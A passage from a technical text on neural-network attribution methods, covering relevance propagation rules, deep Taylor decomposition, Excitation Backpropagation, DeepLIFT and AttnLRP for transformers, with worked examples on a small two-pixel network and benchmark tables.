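In the two-pixel network at (2, 1), the output of 1 splits into relevances of 2, 0 and −1 at the hidden units. The pixels then receive 4 and −2, and the bias of h₁ absorbs −1. With ε = 0.1, the pixel scores shrink to about 3.46 and −1.69. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also used ε = 0.1 to explain a ReLU network for the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic behaviour, and likewise got scores that resembled gradient times input but were smoother. The equivalence depends on the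 activation function. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule did not give meaningful scores when the activation function was not zero at zero, as with the sigmoid. The ratio of a unit's output to its input can be very large for such functions, which concentrates the relevance on a few features.

Bach and colleagues also proposed the alpha-beta rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of later papers, and leaving out the biases, it is

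Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α × pᵢⱼ − β × nᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

where pᵢⱼ is unit i's share of all positive contributions to unit j, and nᵢⱼ is its share of all negative ones. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative contributions and leaves the z-plus rule. When outputs are non-negative, pᵢⱼ is the same quantity as P(i | j). Relevance propagation that applies this rule in every layer is therefore equivalent to Excitation Backpropagation, as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes. The only difference is in scale, because relevance starts at the logit and probability starts at 1. At (3, 3), where y is 3, the z-plus rule gives relevances of 2 and 1 instead of 2/3 and 1/3.

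"Layer-wise relevance propagation" can thus mean gradient times input or Excitation Backpropagation, depending on the rule. At (2, 1) these give (4, −2) and (1, 0), and both satisfy conservation once we count the bias's share. Conservation is a weak test of an explanation because, as Bach and colleagues themselves pointed out, it doesn't determine a unique map or guarantee a meaningful one.

### Deep Taylor Decomposition

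In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) looked for a principled reason to choose one rule over another. Their method explains each unit separately with a first-order Taylor expansion around a root point, an input at which the unit's output is zero. Each input's score is the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that input at the root point, multiplied by the difference between the input's actual value and its value at the root point.

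For h₁ at (2, 1), one root point is (1, 1), where 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = 0. Pixel 1 differs by 1 between the two points and its derivative is 2, so it accounts for the whole output of 2. Pixel 2 is the same at both points, so it scores zero. In general, Montavon and colleagues keep the inputs with negative weights fixed and shrink the others by the same proportion until the unit's output reaches zero, which gives the z-plus rule. They chose this path because it never makes an input negative, which suits layers that follow a ReLU.

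The scores depend on the choice of root point. The nearest root point to (2, 1) is (1.2, 1.4), and expanding around it gives pixel 1 a score of 1.6 and pixel 2 a score of 0.4. Montavon and colleagues also derived this nearest-root rule, for inputs that can take any value. Pixel 2's score is positive even though pixel 2 lowers h₁, because moving from the input to the root point raises pixel 2. The Taylor expansion therefore clarifies what the z-plus rule's scores measure, but it doesn't show that this is the right thing to measure.

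The derivation also requires that biases be zero or negative, and that the explained function be zero when the object is absent and positive when it is present. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged that allowing only positive scores amounts to assuming that no pixel contradicts the decision. They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, with a small network trained to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The pixel scores added up to the output and fell mostly on the right digit. But Ancona and colleagues found negative evidence in their own image and text tasks, and such evidence can help a classifier choose between similar classes.

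### Subtracting the map for "not this class"

Zhang and colleagues found that the plain map often failed to separate objects in the same photograph. When they used GoogleNet, a standard image classifier, to compute a map for "elephant" on a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the zebra remained prominent. Rebuffi and colleagues later measured this problem on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. The plain maps for the most and least probable classes had a correlation close to 1. Sixt and colleagues traced this similarity to repeated multiplication by matrices without negative entries.

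Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation adds an imaginary "not elephant" output unit, which has the elephant unit's weights with their signs reversed. It subtracts the "not elephant" map from the elephant map and sets negative results to zero. Units that receive probability from both outputs cancel, as *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) explains, and those that favour the class stand out. Since the probabilities in each layer depend linearly on those in the layer above, one can subtract just below the output and send the difference down in a single pass.

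In the two-pixel network at (2, 1), the opposite unit has weights of −1, −2 and 1. All of its probability goes through h₃ to pixel 2, so its map is (0, 1). Subtracting this from the original map, (1, 0), gives (1, −1), which shows pixel 2 as evidence against the output, but setting negative scores to zero turns the result back into (1, 0). The reversal affects only the top layer. If the output were h₁ alone, the opposite unit would have no positive weights and its map would be empty, so even the unclipped difference would not show that pixel 2 lowers h₁.

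### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game to measure how well a map separates objects. They gave each method the name of an object in a photograph and took the highest point of its map. The point was a hit if it fell on or within 15 pixels of an object of that class, and they averaged the hit rate over classes. They used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 40,137 from COCO, two collections with annotated objects. A difficult subset contained photographs in which the named object was small and at least one other class was present.

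They tested three classifiers and retrained only the output layer of each for the new classes. The table gives the percentage of hits with GoogleNet. The deconvnet is the improved version by Springenberg and colleagues. Class activation mapping weights the last feature maps by their importance to the class.

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
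| Center of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Deconvnet | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Class activation mapping | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation Backpropagation | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive version | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The plain method did about as well as the gradient, but it did worse with CNN-S, an improved version of AlexNet, scoring 73.7% against 78.6% on all the VOC photographs. The contrastive version's improvement therefore comes from the subtraction. Subtracting an opposite map also raised the deconvnet's score from 49.4% to 67.7% on the difficult VOC photographs. Without normalization, the contrastive version fell from 72.3% to 41.6%, and rescaling the two finished maps before subtracting them brought it back up only to 58.1%.

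Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the VOC test with VGG-16 and ResNet50, comparing the methods at their best layers. With ResNet50, the contrastive version scored 82.2% on difficult photographs, and the ordinary gradient multiplied by a hidden layer's activations scored 81.9%. With VGG-16, the simpler method scored higher, 74.5% to 67.0%. Good localization therefore doesn't require modifying the backward pass. Zhang and colleagues found a large advantage over the gradient at the pixels, but it doesn't extend to the gradient combined with hidden activations.

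The order of the two versions reversed when Zhang and colleagues used maps from GoogleNet to draw boxes around the main objects in about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A box was correct if its overlap with the annotated box was at least half of the area the two covered together. The plain version had an error of 38.7%, against 41.6% for the gradient and 57.0% for the contrastive version. Subtraction usually leaves only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to point at the object but too little to draw a box around it.

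They also trained a classifier on about 6 million stock photographs to predict some 18,000 tags, and used its maps to match caption phrases to regions of 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k Entities. The top-ranked region was correct for 28.5% of phrases with the plain method, 26.2% with the contrastive version and 24.3% with the gradient. For small regions, the contrastive version was correct for 21.2%, the plain method for 15.0% and the gradient for 7.6%.

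### Locating an object and finding the model's reason

A high score in the pointing game is evidence that a map contains information about the class. On the difficult VOC photographs, always choosing the center scores 42.6%, and a map that highlighted every object equally would often point to the wrong one. The classifiers were trained on image labels without object locations, so the additional information in the contrastive version's maps must have come from the network's response to the photograph.

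But the score assumes that the network's evidence is on the object. In one photograph, the map for "sink" pointed to the faucet. Zhang and colleagues list this as a failure and attribute it to how often the two appear together. If the classifier did recognize sinks by their faucets, the map was faithful but still counted as a miss in the pointing game. In another photograph, the map for the tag "father" concentrated on the child. Zhang and colleagues treated this as a discovery about the classifier, which may have learned to associate fathers with children. The pointing game can't distinguish such a discovery from an error in the map.

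*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied relevance propagation to a neural network and an older type of classifier, both of which recognized the horses in PASCAL VOC 2007 accurately. For the network, the relevance fell on the horse and rider, but for the older classifier it fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". For the older classifier, a map that pointed to the horse would have scored better in the pointing game but hidden its reliance on the tag.

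Even a faithful map may not make the reason for a network's decision obvious. Bach and colleagues had noticed that blue sky seemed to count toward the class "aeroplane" in another classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their neural network partly recognized aeroplanes by the uniform blue padding that software had added to make the photographs square. They missed this when they looked through the maps for all 20 classes and noticed it only after grouping similar maps by computer. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that it relied on the padding.

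## How DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with differences from a reference

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) compares a network's response to an input with its response to a neutral reference input, such as a black image, and distributes the difference between the two outputs among the input elements. The backward pass resembles ordinary backpropagation, but it replaces the derivative at each ReLU with the change in the unit's output from the reference divided by the change in its input. Unlike Guided Backpropagation and Excitation Backpropagation, DeepLIFT keeps negative signals, so its maps can show evidence against a class. But the scores depend on the reference and can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

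### Saturation and jumps at a threshold

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, set out to fix two faults of gradient maps. One is saturation, where the output has levelled off. Their example is a small network with two inputs:

h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)
y = 1 − h

The output rises with i₁ + i₂ until the sum reaches 1, and then it stays at 1. At (1, 1), h is off and both derivatives are zero, so the gradient map is blank even though the inputs have raised the output from 0 to 1. Guided Backpropagation also gives a blank map. Removing one input at a time shows no effect either, because the other input keeps the output at 1.

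The other fault is that a tiny change in the input can make the score jump where a ReLU switches on. For example, a single unit with a bias of −10 computes y = ReLU(x − 10). Just below x = 10, gradient times input gives x a score of zero. At x = 10.01, it gives x a score of 10.01 and the bias a score of −10, although the output is only 0.01.

Measuring from a reference avoids the jump. If the reference is x = 0, the output rises from 0 to 0.01, and x gets a score of 0.01 because it is the only input that changed. Integrated Gradients also fixes both faults, but it needs many gradient computations. DeepLIFT runs the network on the actual input and the reference, then needs only one backward pass.

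### Multipliers and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT first runs the network on the reference input and records the value of every unit. It writes Δ for the difference between a unit's value on the actual input and its value on the reference. The contribution C(Δxᵢ, Δt) is the part of the change in a target unit t that the method attributes to the change in xᵢ. These contributions must satisfy

Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

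which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. At the input, this is the same requirement as the completeness of Integrated Gradients. Biases receive nothing because they are the same in both runs and cancel.

The multiplier is the contribution per unit of change:

m(Δx, Δt) = C(Δx, Δt) / Δx

A multiplier in DeepLIFT is like a derivative, but for a finite change from the reference instead of an infinitesimal one. Multipliers also follow a chain rule, so DeepLIFT gets the multiplier from an input to the output by multiplying the multipliers along each path and adding the products, just as backpropagation does with derivatives.

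At a weighted sum, the Linear rule uses the weight itself as the multiplier. At an activation function h = f(z), the Rescale rule uses

m = Δh / Δz = (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

where z⁰ is the value of z on the reference. When z is very close to z⁰, the denominator is nearly zero, and DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative instead.

In the saturation example with reference (0, 0), the sum inside h falls from 1 to −1 while h falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore −1 / −2 = ½, although the derivative is zero. Both weights on the path from each input to y are −1, so each input gets a score of ½, and the scores add up to the output's rise of 1.

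Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit instead of the final probability, because summation-to-delta gives misleading scores when the probability is saturated. Suppose a sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability, receives x₁ + x₂. In the reference, both inputs are 0 and the probability is 0.5. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability rises almost to 1 and x₁ gets a score of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is again almost 1 but each input gets 0.25, so the score of x₁ has halved although its value has doubled. For networks with several classes, Shrikumar and colleagues also suggest subtracting an element's average contribution across all logits from its contribution to each one, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

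### RevealCancel and the smaller of two inputs

The Rescale rule can hide an input that matters. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that outputs the smaller of two non-negative inputs:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output are both 2, so its multiplier is 1. The output of 2 splits into 3 from i₁ and −1 from i₂. Since the network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, the score of i₁ is 3 − 3 = 0 and the score of i₂ is 0 − (−1) = 1. The smaller input gets all the credit, although setting either input to zero would make the network's output zero. Gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients also give all the credit to one input here.

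The RevealCancel rule treats the contributions that raise a sum separately from those that lower it. It calls their totals Δz⁺ and Δz⁻ and divides the change in the unit's output between them:

Δh⁺ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]
Δh⁻ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

Each line averages the effects of adding one group before and after the other. The multiplier is then Δh⁺/Δz⁺ for the positive group and Δh⁻/Δz⁻ for the negative group.

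In the example, Δz⁺ is 3 and Δz⁻ is −1. Adding the positive group raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, so Δh⁺ is the average, 2.5. Adding the negative group has no effect if it comes first, because the ReLU is still at zero, and lowers the output by 1 if it comes second, so Δh⁻ is −0.5. The final scores are 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for i₁ and 0.5 for i₂.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other. The equal split reflects that the output needs both inputs. Giving all the credit to the smaller input reflects that only this input limits the output, since raising the larger one would not change the output.

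RevealCancel also has the disadvantage that it may pass a signal through a unit that stays off because its input is only noise. This can happen because the positive group alone could have switched the unit on. The Rescale rule passes nothing through such a unit.

### The two-pixel network under every method

In the two-pixel network with input (2, 1) and reference (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. The Rescale rule gives these multipliers at the ReLUs.

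| Unit | Sum on the reference | Sum on the input | Change in sum | Change in output | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| h₂ | −4 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pixel 1 has weight 2 into h₁, so its multiplier is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. It changed by 2, so its score is 8/3. Pixel 2 has a multiplier of −1 × 2/3 = −2/3 through h₁ and −1 through h₃, which add up to −5/3. It changed by 1, so its score is also −5/3.

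RevealCancel changes only the result at h₁, where pixel 1 contributes 4 to the sum and pixel 2 contributes −1. Pixel 1 raises h₁ by 3 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second, an average of 5/2. Pixel 2 lowers h₁ by 0 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, an average of ½, and it lowers the output by another 1 through h₃. Pixel 1 therefore scores 5/2 and pixel 2 scores −3/2.

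The table compares these scores with those of the earlier methods at the same input.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Absolute gradient | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 1 | 2.1 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.1 | 3.46 | −1.69 | 1.77 |
| Deconvnet | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | −1 | 1 |
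| RectGrad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Excitation Backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8/3 | −5/3 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 8/3 | −5/3 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 5/2 | −3/2 | 1 |
| Drop in output when the pixel is set to zero | 2 | −2 | 0 |

A method's scores can add up to 1 without accounting for the output. Excitation Backpropagation's scores add up to 1 because they are probabilities, and Guided Backpropagation's do so here by coincidence. At (0, 1), the output is −1 and the guided map is blank, but both DeepLIFT rules give (0, −1). DeepLIFT's maps also change when random weights replace the trained ones, according to evidence Sarpong and Commey collected.

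The RevealCancel scores in this example are exactly the Shapley values of the two pixels. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a payoff among cooperating players by adding them in every possible order and averaging how much the payoff changes when each one joins. In a network, an input joins when it changes from its reference value to its actual value. Pixel 1 raises the output by 3 if it joins first and by 2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5/2. Pixel 2 lowers the output by 1 if it joins first and by 2 if it joins second, so its value is −3/2. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for many inputs because there are too many combinations, and *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes DeepLIFT as an efficient approximation. RevealCancel reduces the computation by considering only two groups at each unit. Within a group, it divides the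 credit in proportion to the contributions, which can differ from the Shapley value. At the input (3, 2), h₂ has an output of 1, but neither pixel could switch it on alone, so the Shapley values for h₂ are ½ and ½, while RevealCancel gives 3/5 and 2/5. The Rescale rule is a rougher approximation. Sarpong and Commey say that DeepSHAP, which uses Rescale to estimate Shapley values, is exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single reference, but this is not true in the example, where Rescale gives 8/3 and −5/3 instead of 5/2 and −3/2.

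### Erasing parts of digits

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on a network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 99.2% accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. To choose which pixels to erase, they subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). Across 1,000 test images of the original digit, they measured how far this moved the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities, toward the target.

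DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the log-odds the most. Guided Backpropagation did poorly, which Shrikumar and colleagues thought might be because it discards negative signals. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and doubling its number of steps from 5 to 10 made little difference. They inferred that saturation and threshold jumps are uncommon on these images. If so, DeepLIFT's advantage here came from RevealCancel's separate treatment of positive and negative contributions, rather than from fixing the two faults that motivated DeepLIFT. Consistent with this, using the Rescale rule in some layers lowered performance.

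The test suits methods that use a black image as the reference, because erasing a pixel sets it to its reference value. This can't explain DeepLIFT's advantage over Integrated Gradients, which used the same reference. The test images are simple, with a uniform background, and a black reference is a less obvious choice for a photograph.

### Finding planted patterns in DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues' other experiment used artificial DNA, in which they knew where the informative patterns were. GATA1 and TAL1 are proteins that bind to short DNA patterns called motifs. The researchers generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of each protein's motif. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. They trained one network to predict whether each sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained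 GATA1's and whether it contained TAL1's.

They then compared the score of each possible motif with how closely it matched the known pattern. A TAL1 motif should score high for the TAL1 question and near zero for the GATA1 question. In these data, TAL1 motifs were equally common with and without GATA1, so they gave the network no information about GATA1. For the question about both motifs, each should score higher when the other is present.

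Guided Backpropagation, multiplied by the difference from the reference, wrongly gave TAL1 motifs positive scores for the GATA1 question, and its scores for the question about both motifs didn't show that the two worked together. Like gradient times input, it also had the threshold fault. Both methods' scores jumped at a certain strength of match and barely changed above it, so a weak match could score as highly as a strong one. The other methods' scores rose more gradually.

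On the task of detecting both motifs, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes made a different error, giving a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less. This task resembles the min example because the answer depends on two things being present together. RevealCancel and Guided Backpropagation did not make this error.

The best DeepLIFT version used the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues suggested that a convolutional unit acts as a motif detector. If the unit stays off, its input may be only noise, and the Rescale rule blocks that noise. But on the digits, replacing RevealCancel with the Rescale rule made the results worse. A user therefore has to choose the rules as well as the reference, and has no obvious way to check the choice without planted patterns.

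The scores also depended on how many copies of a motif the sequence contained. When a sequence contained several TAL1 motifs, the credit for TAL1's presence was divided among them. A low score for one copy therefore doesn't mean it wouldn't have affected the network's output if it had been the only one.

### A gradient with substituted derivatives

Ancona and colleagues showed that the Rescale rule and several other methods are variations on the same calculation. Each applies the chain rule but may replace the derivative at each activation function with another factor. The methods also differ in what they multiply the result by at the input.

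| Method | Factor at an activation function f | Multiplied at the input by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | x |
| Epsilon rule, with negligible ε | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | x − x⁰ |

A programmer can therefore implement DeepLIFT easily by replacing the derivative of the activation function in standard software and leaving the rest of backpropagation unchanged. In a ReLU network without biases, an all-zero reference gives zero at every hidden unit, so all three factors are the same and the methods coincide. The Rescale rule with a black reference therefore improves on gradient times input only if the network has biases. Both faults that DeepLIFT was designed to fix came from examples with a bias.

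The Rescale factor is also the average derivative of f between z⁰ and z. Integrated Gradients instead averages the derivative of the whole network along the straight line from the reference to the input. In a network with one hidden layer, the two methods agree exactly. The sum inside each hidden unit changes at a constant rate along that line, so averaging the derivative of f along the line is the same as averaging it between z⁰ and z. Both methods therefore give (8/3, −5/3) for the two-pixel network.

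Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on deeper networks by setting random groups of input elements to zero and measuring how well the sum of the elements' scores predicted the change in output. They used 100 random groups of each size for each input and averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients behaved very similarly on digits, small photographs and ImageNet photographs. However, on Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods, including these two, were poor at predicting whether an element raised or lowered the output.

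The agreement did not hold for an LSTM, a sequence network whose gates multiply one signal by another. Ancona and colleagues illustrated the problem with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 2. Their version of DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative for the multiplication, which gives each input a score of 2. The scores add up to 4 instead of 2, so summation-to-delta fails. Integrated Gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2.

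### Different maps for the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Their example has two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input, because the sums inside their outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output zero. At (3, 1), both output 1. With reference (0, 0), however, the Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

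The difference arises because the Rescale rule uses only the two ends of the straight line from the reference to the input. Along that line, the sum inside g's outer ReLU starts at 0, falls to −1/3 and then rises to 1, so the ReLU is off for the first half and its average derivative is ½. The Rescale rule gives the ReLU a multiplier of 1, because the sum and the ReLU's output both rise by 1 from one end to the other. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, make the general point that averaging the derivative at each activation function needn't give the average gradient of the whole network.

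Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences, but it fails only where a unit has several inputs. In a chain of units with one input each, every intermediate difference cancels and the multipliers give the right answer.

RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both f and g, but it isn't implementation invariant either. For ReLU(a + b − 4), where a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂), it gives x₁ a score of 0.6 and x₂ a score of 0.4 at (3, 2), with reference (0, 0). Replacing a with 2a − a′, where a′ is a second unit identical to a, leaves the function unchanged. But RevealCancel now treats the negative contribution from a′ separately, and the scores become 0.375 and 0.625, which reverses the ranking of the two inputs.

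The networks f and g work differently inside, so a method that explained their internal steps could reasonably describe them differently. But DeepLIFT's map has scores only for the inputs, and readers can't tell which part of it comes from the function and which from the way the network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training could produce either network, depending on how it started. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) likewise treats invariance as a way to keep details of the architecture out of the scores. DeepLIFT's dependence on implementation is a real weakness if someone wants to compare two networks by their maps. It is less serious for a single network when Integrated Gradients, which is invariant, gives nearly the same map, and a user can check that directly.

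Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as implementation invariant in one table, but in another they say that this depends on the architecture. The example of f and g contains only linear layers and ReLUs, so the first entry can't be right in general.

They also say that the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients agree when the network contains only linear layers and activation functions that never decrease, there is a single reference, and the input is very close to it. They say that additions, concatenation, group normalization and attention break the agreement. Addition and concatenation are linear, so the Linear rule should handle them correctly, but normalization and attention combine signals in ways that the Rescale rule doesn't cover. The distance condition is the most restrictive, because a photograph is usually far from a black reference image. Very close to the reference, both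 methods reduce to the gradient times the change in the input, but farther away they can disagree even in a simple ReLU network such as g.

### Choosing the reference

A different reference can reverse the sign of a score. In the two-pixel network at (2, 1), pixel 2 scores −5/3 with reference (0, 0) because its presence lowers the output. With reference (2, 2), pixel 1 doesn't change and scores 0. Pixel 2 falls from 2 in the reference to 1 in the input, which raises the output from −1 to 1, so it scores 2. Both maps are correct, but the first compares pixel 2 with a darker value and the second with a brighter one.

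Shrikumar and colleagues advised users to choose a reference by asking what they want to measure differences against. They used an all-zero image for the digits because that is the background. For DNA, where no letter is neutral, they used the average frequency of each letter, or averaged the scores over several shuffled copies of the sequence. They argued that methods without a reference have no advantage, because those methods describe only how the output changes very close to the input. Gradient times input also has a reference, since multiplying by the input amounts to measuring the input's difference from zero.

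Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that dependence on the reference is a fault only when researchers present the resulting map as the only correct one or don't state which reference they used. This argument works when there is a natural reference, such as a blank background for an image of a digit. It is weaker for photographs, because black, grey and blurred references are all defensible and may give different maps. The network may also never have seen such images in training.

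## Modified backward passes in transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, use attention and normalization in every block, and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule doesn't cover either operation. Researchers have adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers mainly by treating some computed quantities as constants during the backward pass. The resulting scores usually do better than plain gradients in tests, but they leave out why the network computed those quantities as it did.

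### Three parts that break the older rules

A transformer splits its input into a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or small patches of an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Three of its operations cause problems for modified backward passes.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each of its parallel heads computes a weighted sum A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + … of values taken from the tokens. The head also computes the weights from the tokens, by scoring each token and applying a softmax to the scores. Attention therefore multiplies two computed quantities. For a product uv, gradient times input assigns uv to each factor, so the attributions add up to twice the output.

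Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides the result by a computed scale, roughly their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers leaves the output almost unchanged, so the gradient-times-input scores sum to nearly zero. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttnLRP* that the share of relevance that disappears is Var/(Var + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only a millionth of the relevance is left. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable.

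Many transformers also replace the ReLU with a smooth activation function such as the GELU, zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The epsilon rule then no longer matches gradient times input, because the derivative f′(z) can differ from the ratio f(z)/z, even in sign. At z = −1, the derivative is −0.083 and the ratio is 0.159.

### Constant factors and equal shares

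The usual remedy is to write each operation as an input multiplied by a factor and to treat that factor as a constant in the backward pass, which leaves the forward pass unchanged.

| Operation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + … | Treat the weights A as constants |
| Layer normalization | (x − mean) / scale | Treat the scale as a constant |
| GELU | zΦ(z) | Treat Φ(z) as a constant |
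| Product of two computed quantities | uv | Give each factor half the relevance |

Each of the first three operations is linear when the factor is held constant, so programmers can use ordinary backpropagation and only have to stop the gradient from flowing through the constant parts. For the GELU, the constant is f(z)/z, the same factor that the Rescale rule uses with a reference of zero. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form of relevance propagation, in which the final score is the input times a gradient with modified local derivatives.

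The equal split applies to products in which neither factor is held constant. It also applies to gated layers, which multiply the outputs of two smaller layers. In the earlier example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), DeepLIFT gave each input a score of 2, although the output was 2. Halving the relevance at the multiplication gives each input a score of 1. Achtibat and colleagues showed that equal shares are the Shapley values of the factors when the baseline is zero, because removing either factor makes the product zero.

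Holding attention weights constant hides how tokens affect the output by competing for attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores of 2.1 and 1, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are 4 and 0, the output is about 3. With constant weights, the first token gets all the relevance and the second gets none. Yet the second token lowers the output by taking weight from the first. If the head could not attend to the second token, the first would have a weight of 1 and the output would rise to 4.

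### AttnLRP

AttnLRP instead sends relevance through the attention weights as well as the values. In the two-token example, it first halves the relevance of 3, giving 1.5 to the first token's value and 1.5 to its weight. The second token's value and weight get nothing, because their product is zero. The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax to the scores:

relevance of score i = sᵢ × (Rᵢ − Aᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ)

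where sᵢ is the score, Aᵢ is the weight and Rᵢ is the relevance that arrived at that weight. The first score gets 2.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5), or about 0.79, and the second gets 1 × (0 − 0.25 × 1.5), or about −0.38. The second token now has a negative share, as it should.

The two scores account for only 0.41 of the 1.5, and the rule treats the rest as a bias. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax gives every token an equal weight even when all the scores are zero. Some earlier methods forced all the relevance back onto the scores, so a score of zero could receive relevance and the next step would divide by zero. On a passage about Mount Everest, two such methods produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵ in the language model LLaMA 2-7b, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

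Because of its softmax rule, AttnLRP, like DeepLIFT, can give different explanations of the same function. In the example, subtracting 1 from both scores changes neither the weights nor the output, but the scores' relevances become 0.41 and 0.

To test the method, Achtibat and colleagues replaced parts of the input with zeros, once starting from the most relevant parts and once from the least relevant. The table gives the area between the two resulting curves of the network's output, and a larger area is better. ViT-B-16 is a transformer that classifies images. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the network on many altered inputs.

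| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | not tested | not tested |
| Constant attention, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
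| Constant attention, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
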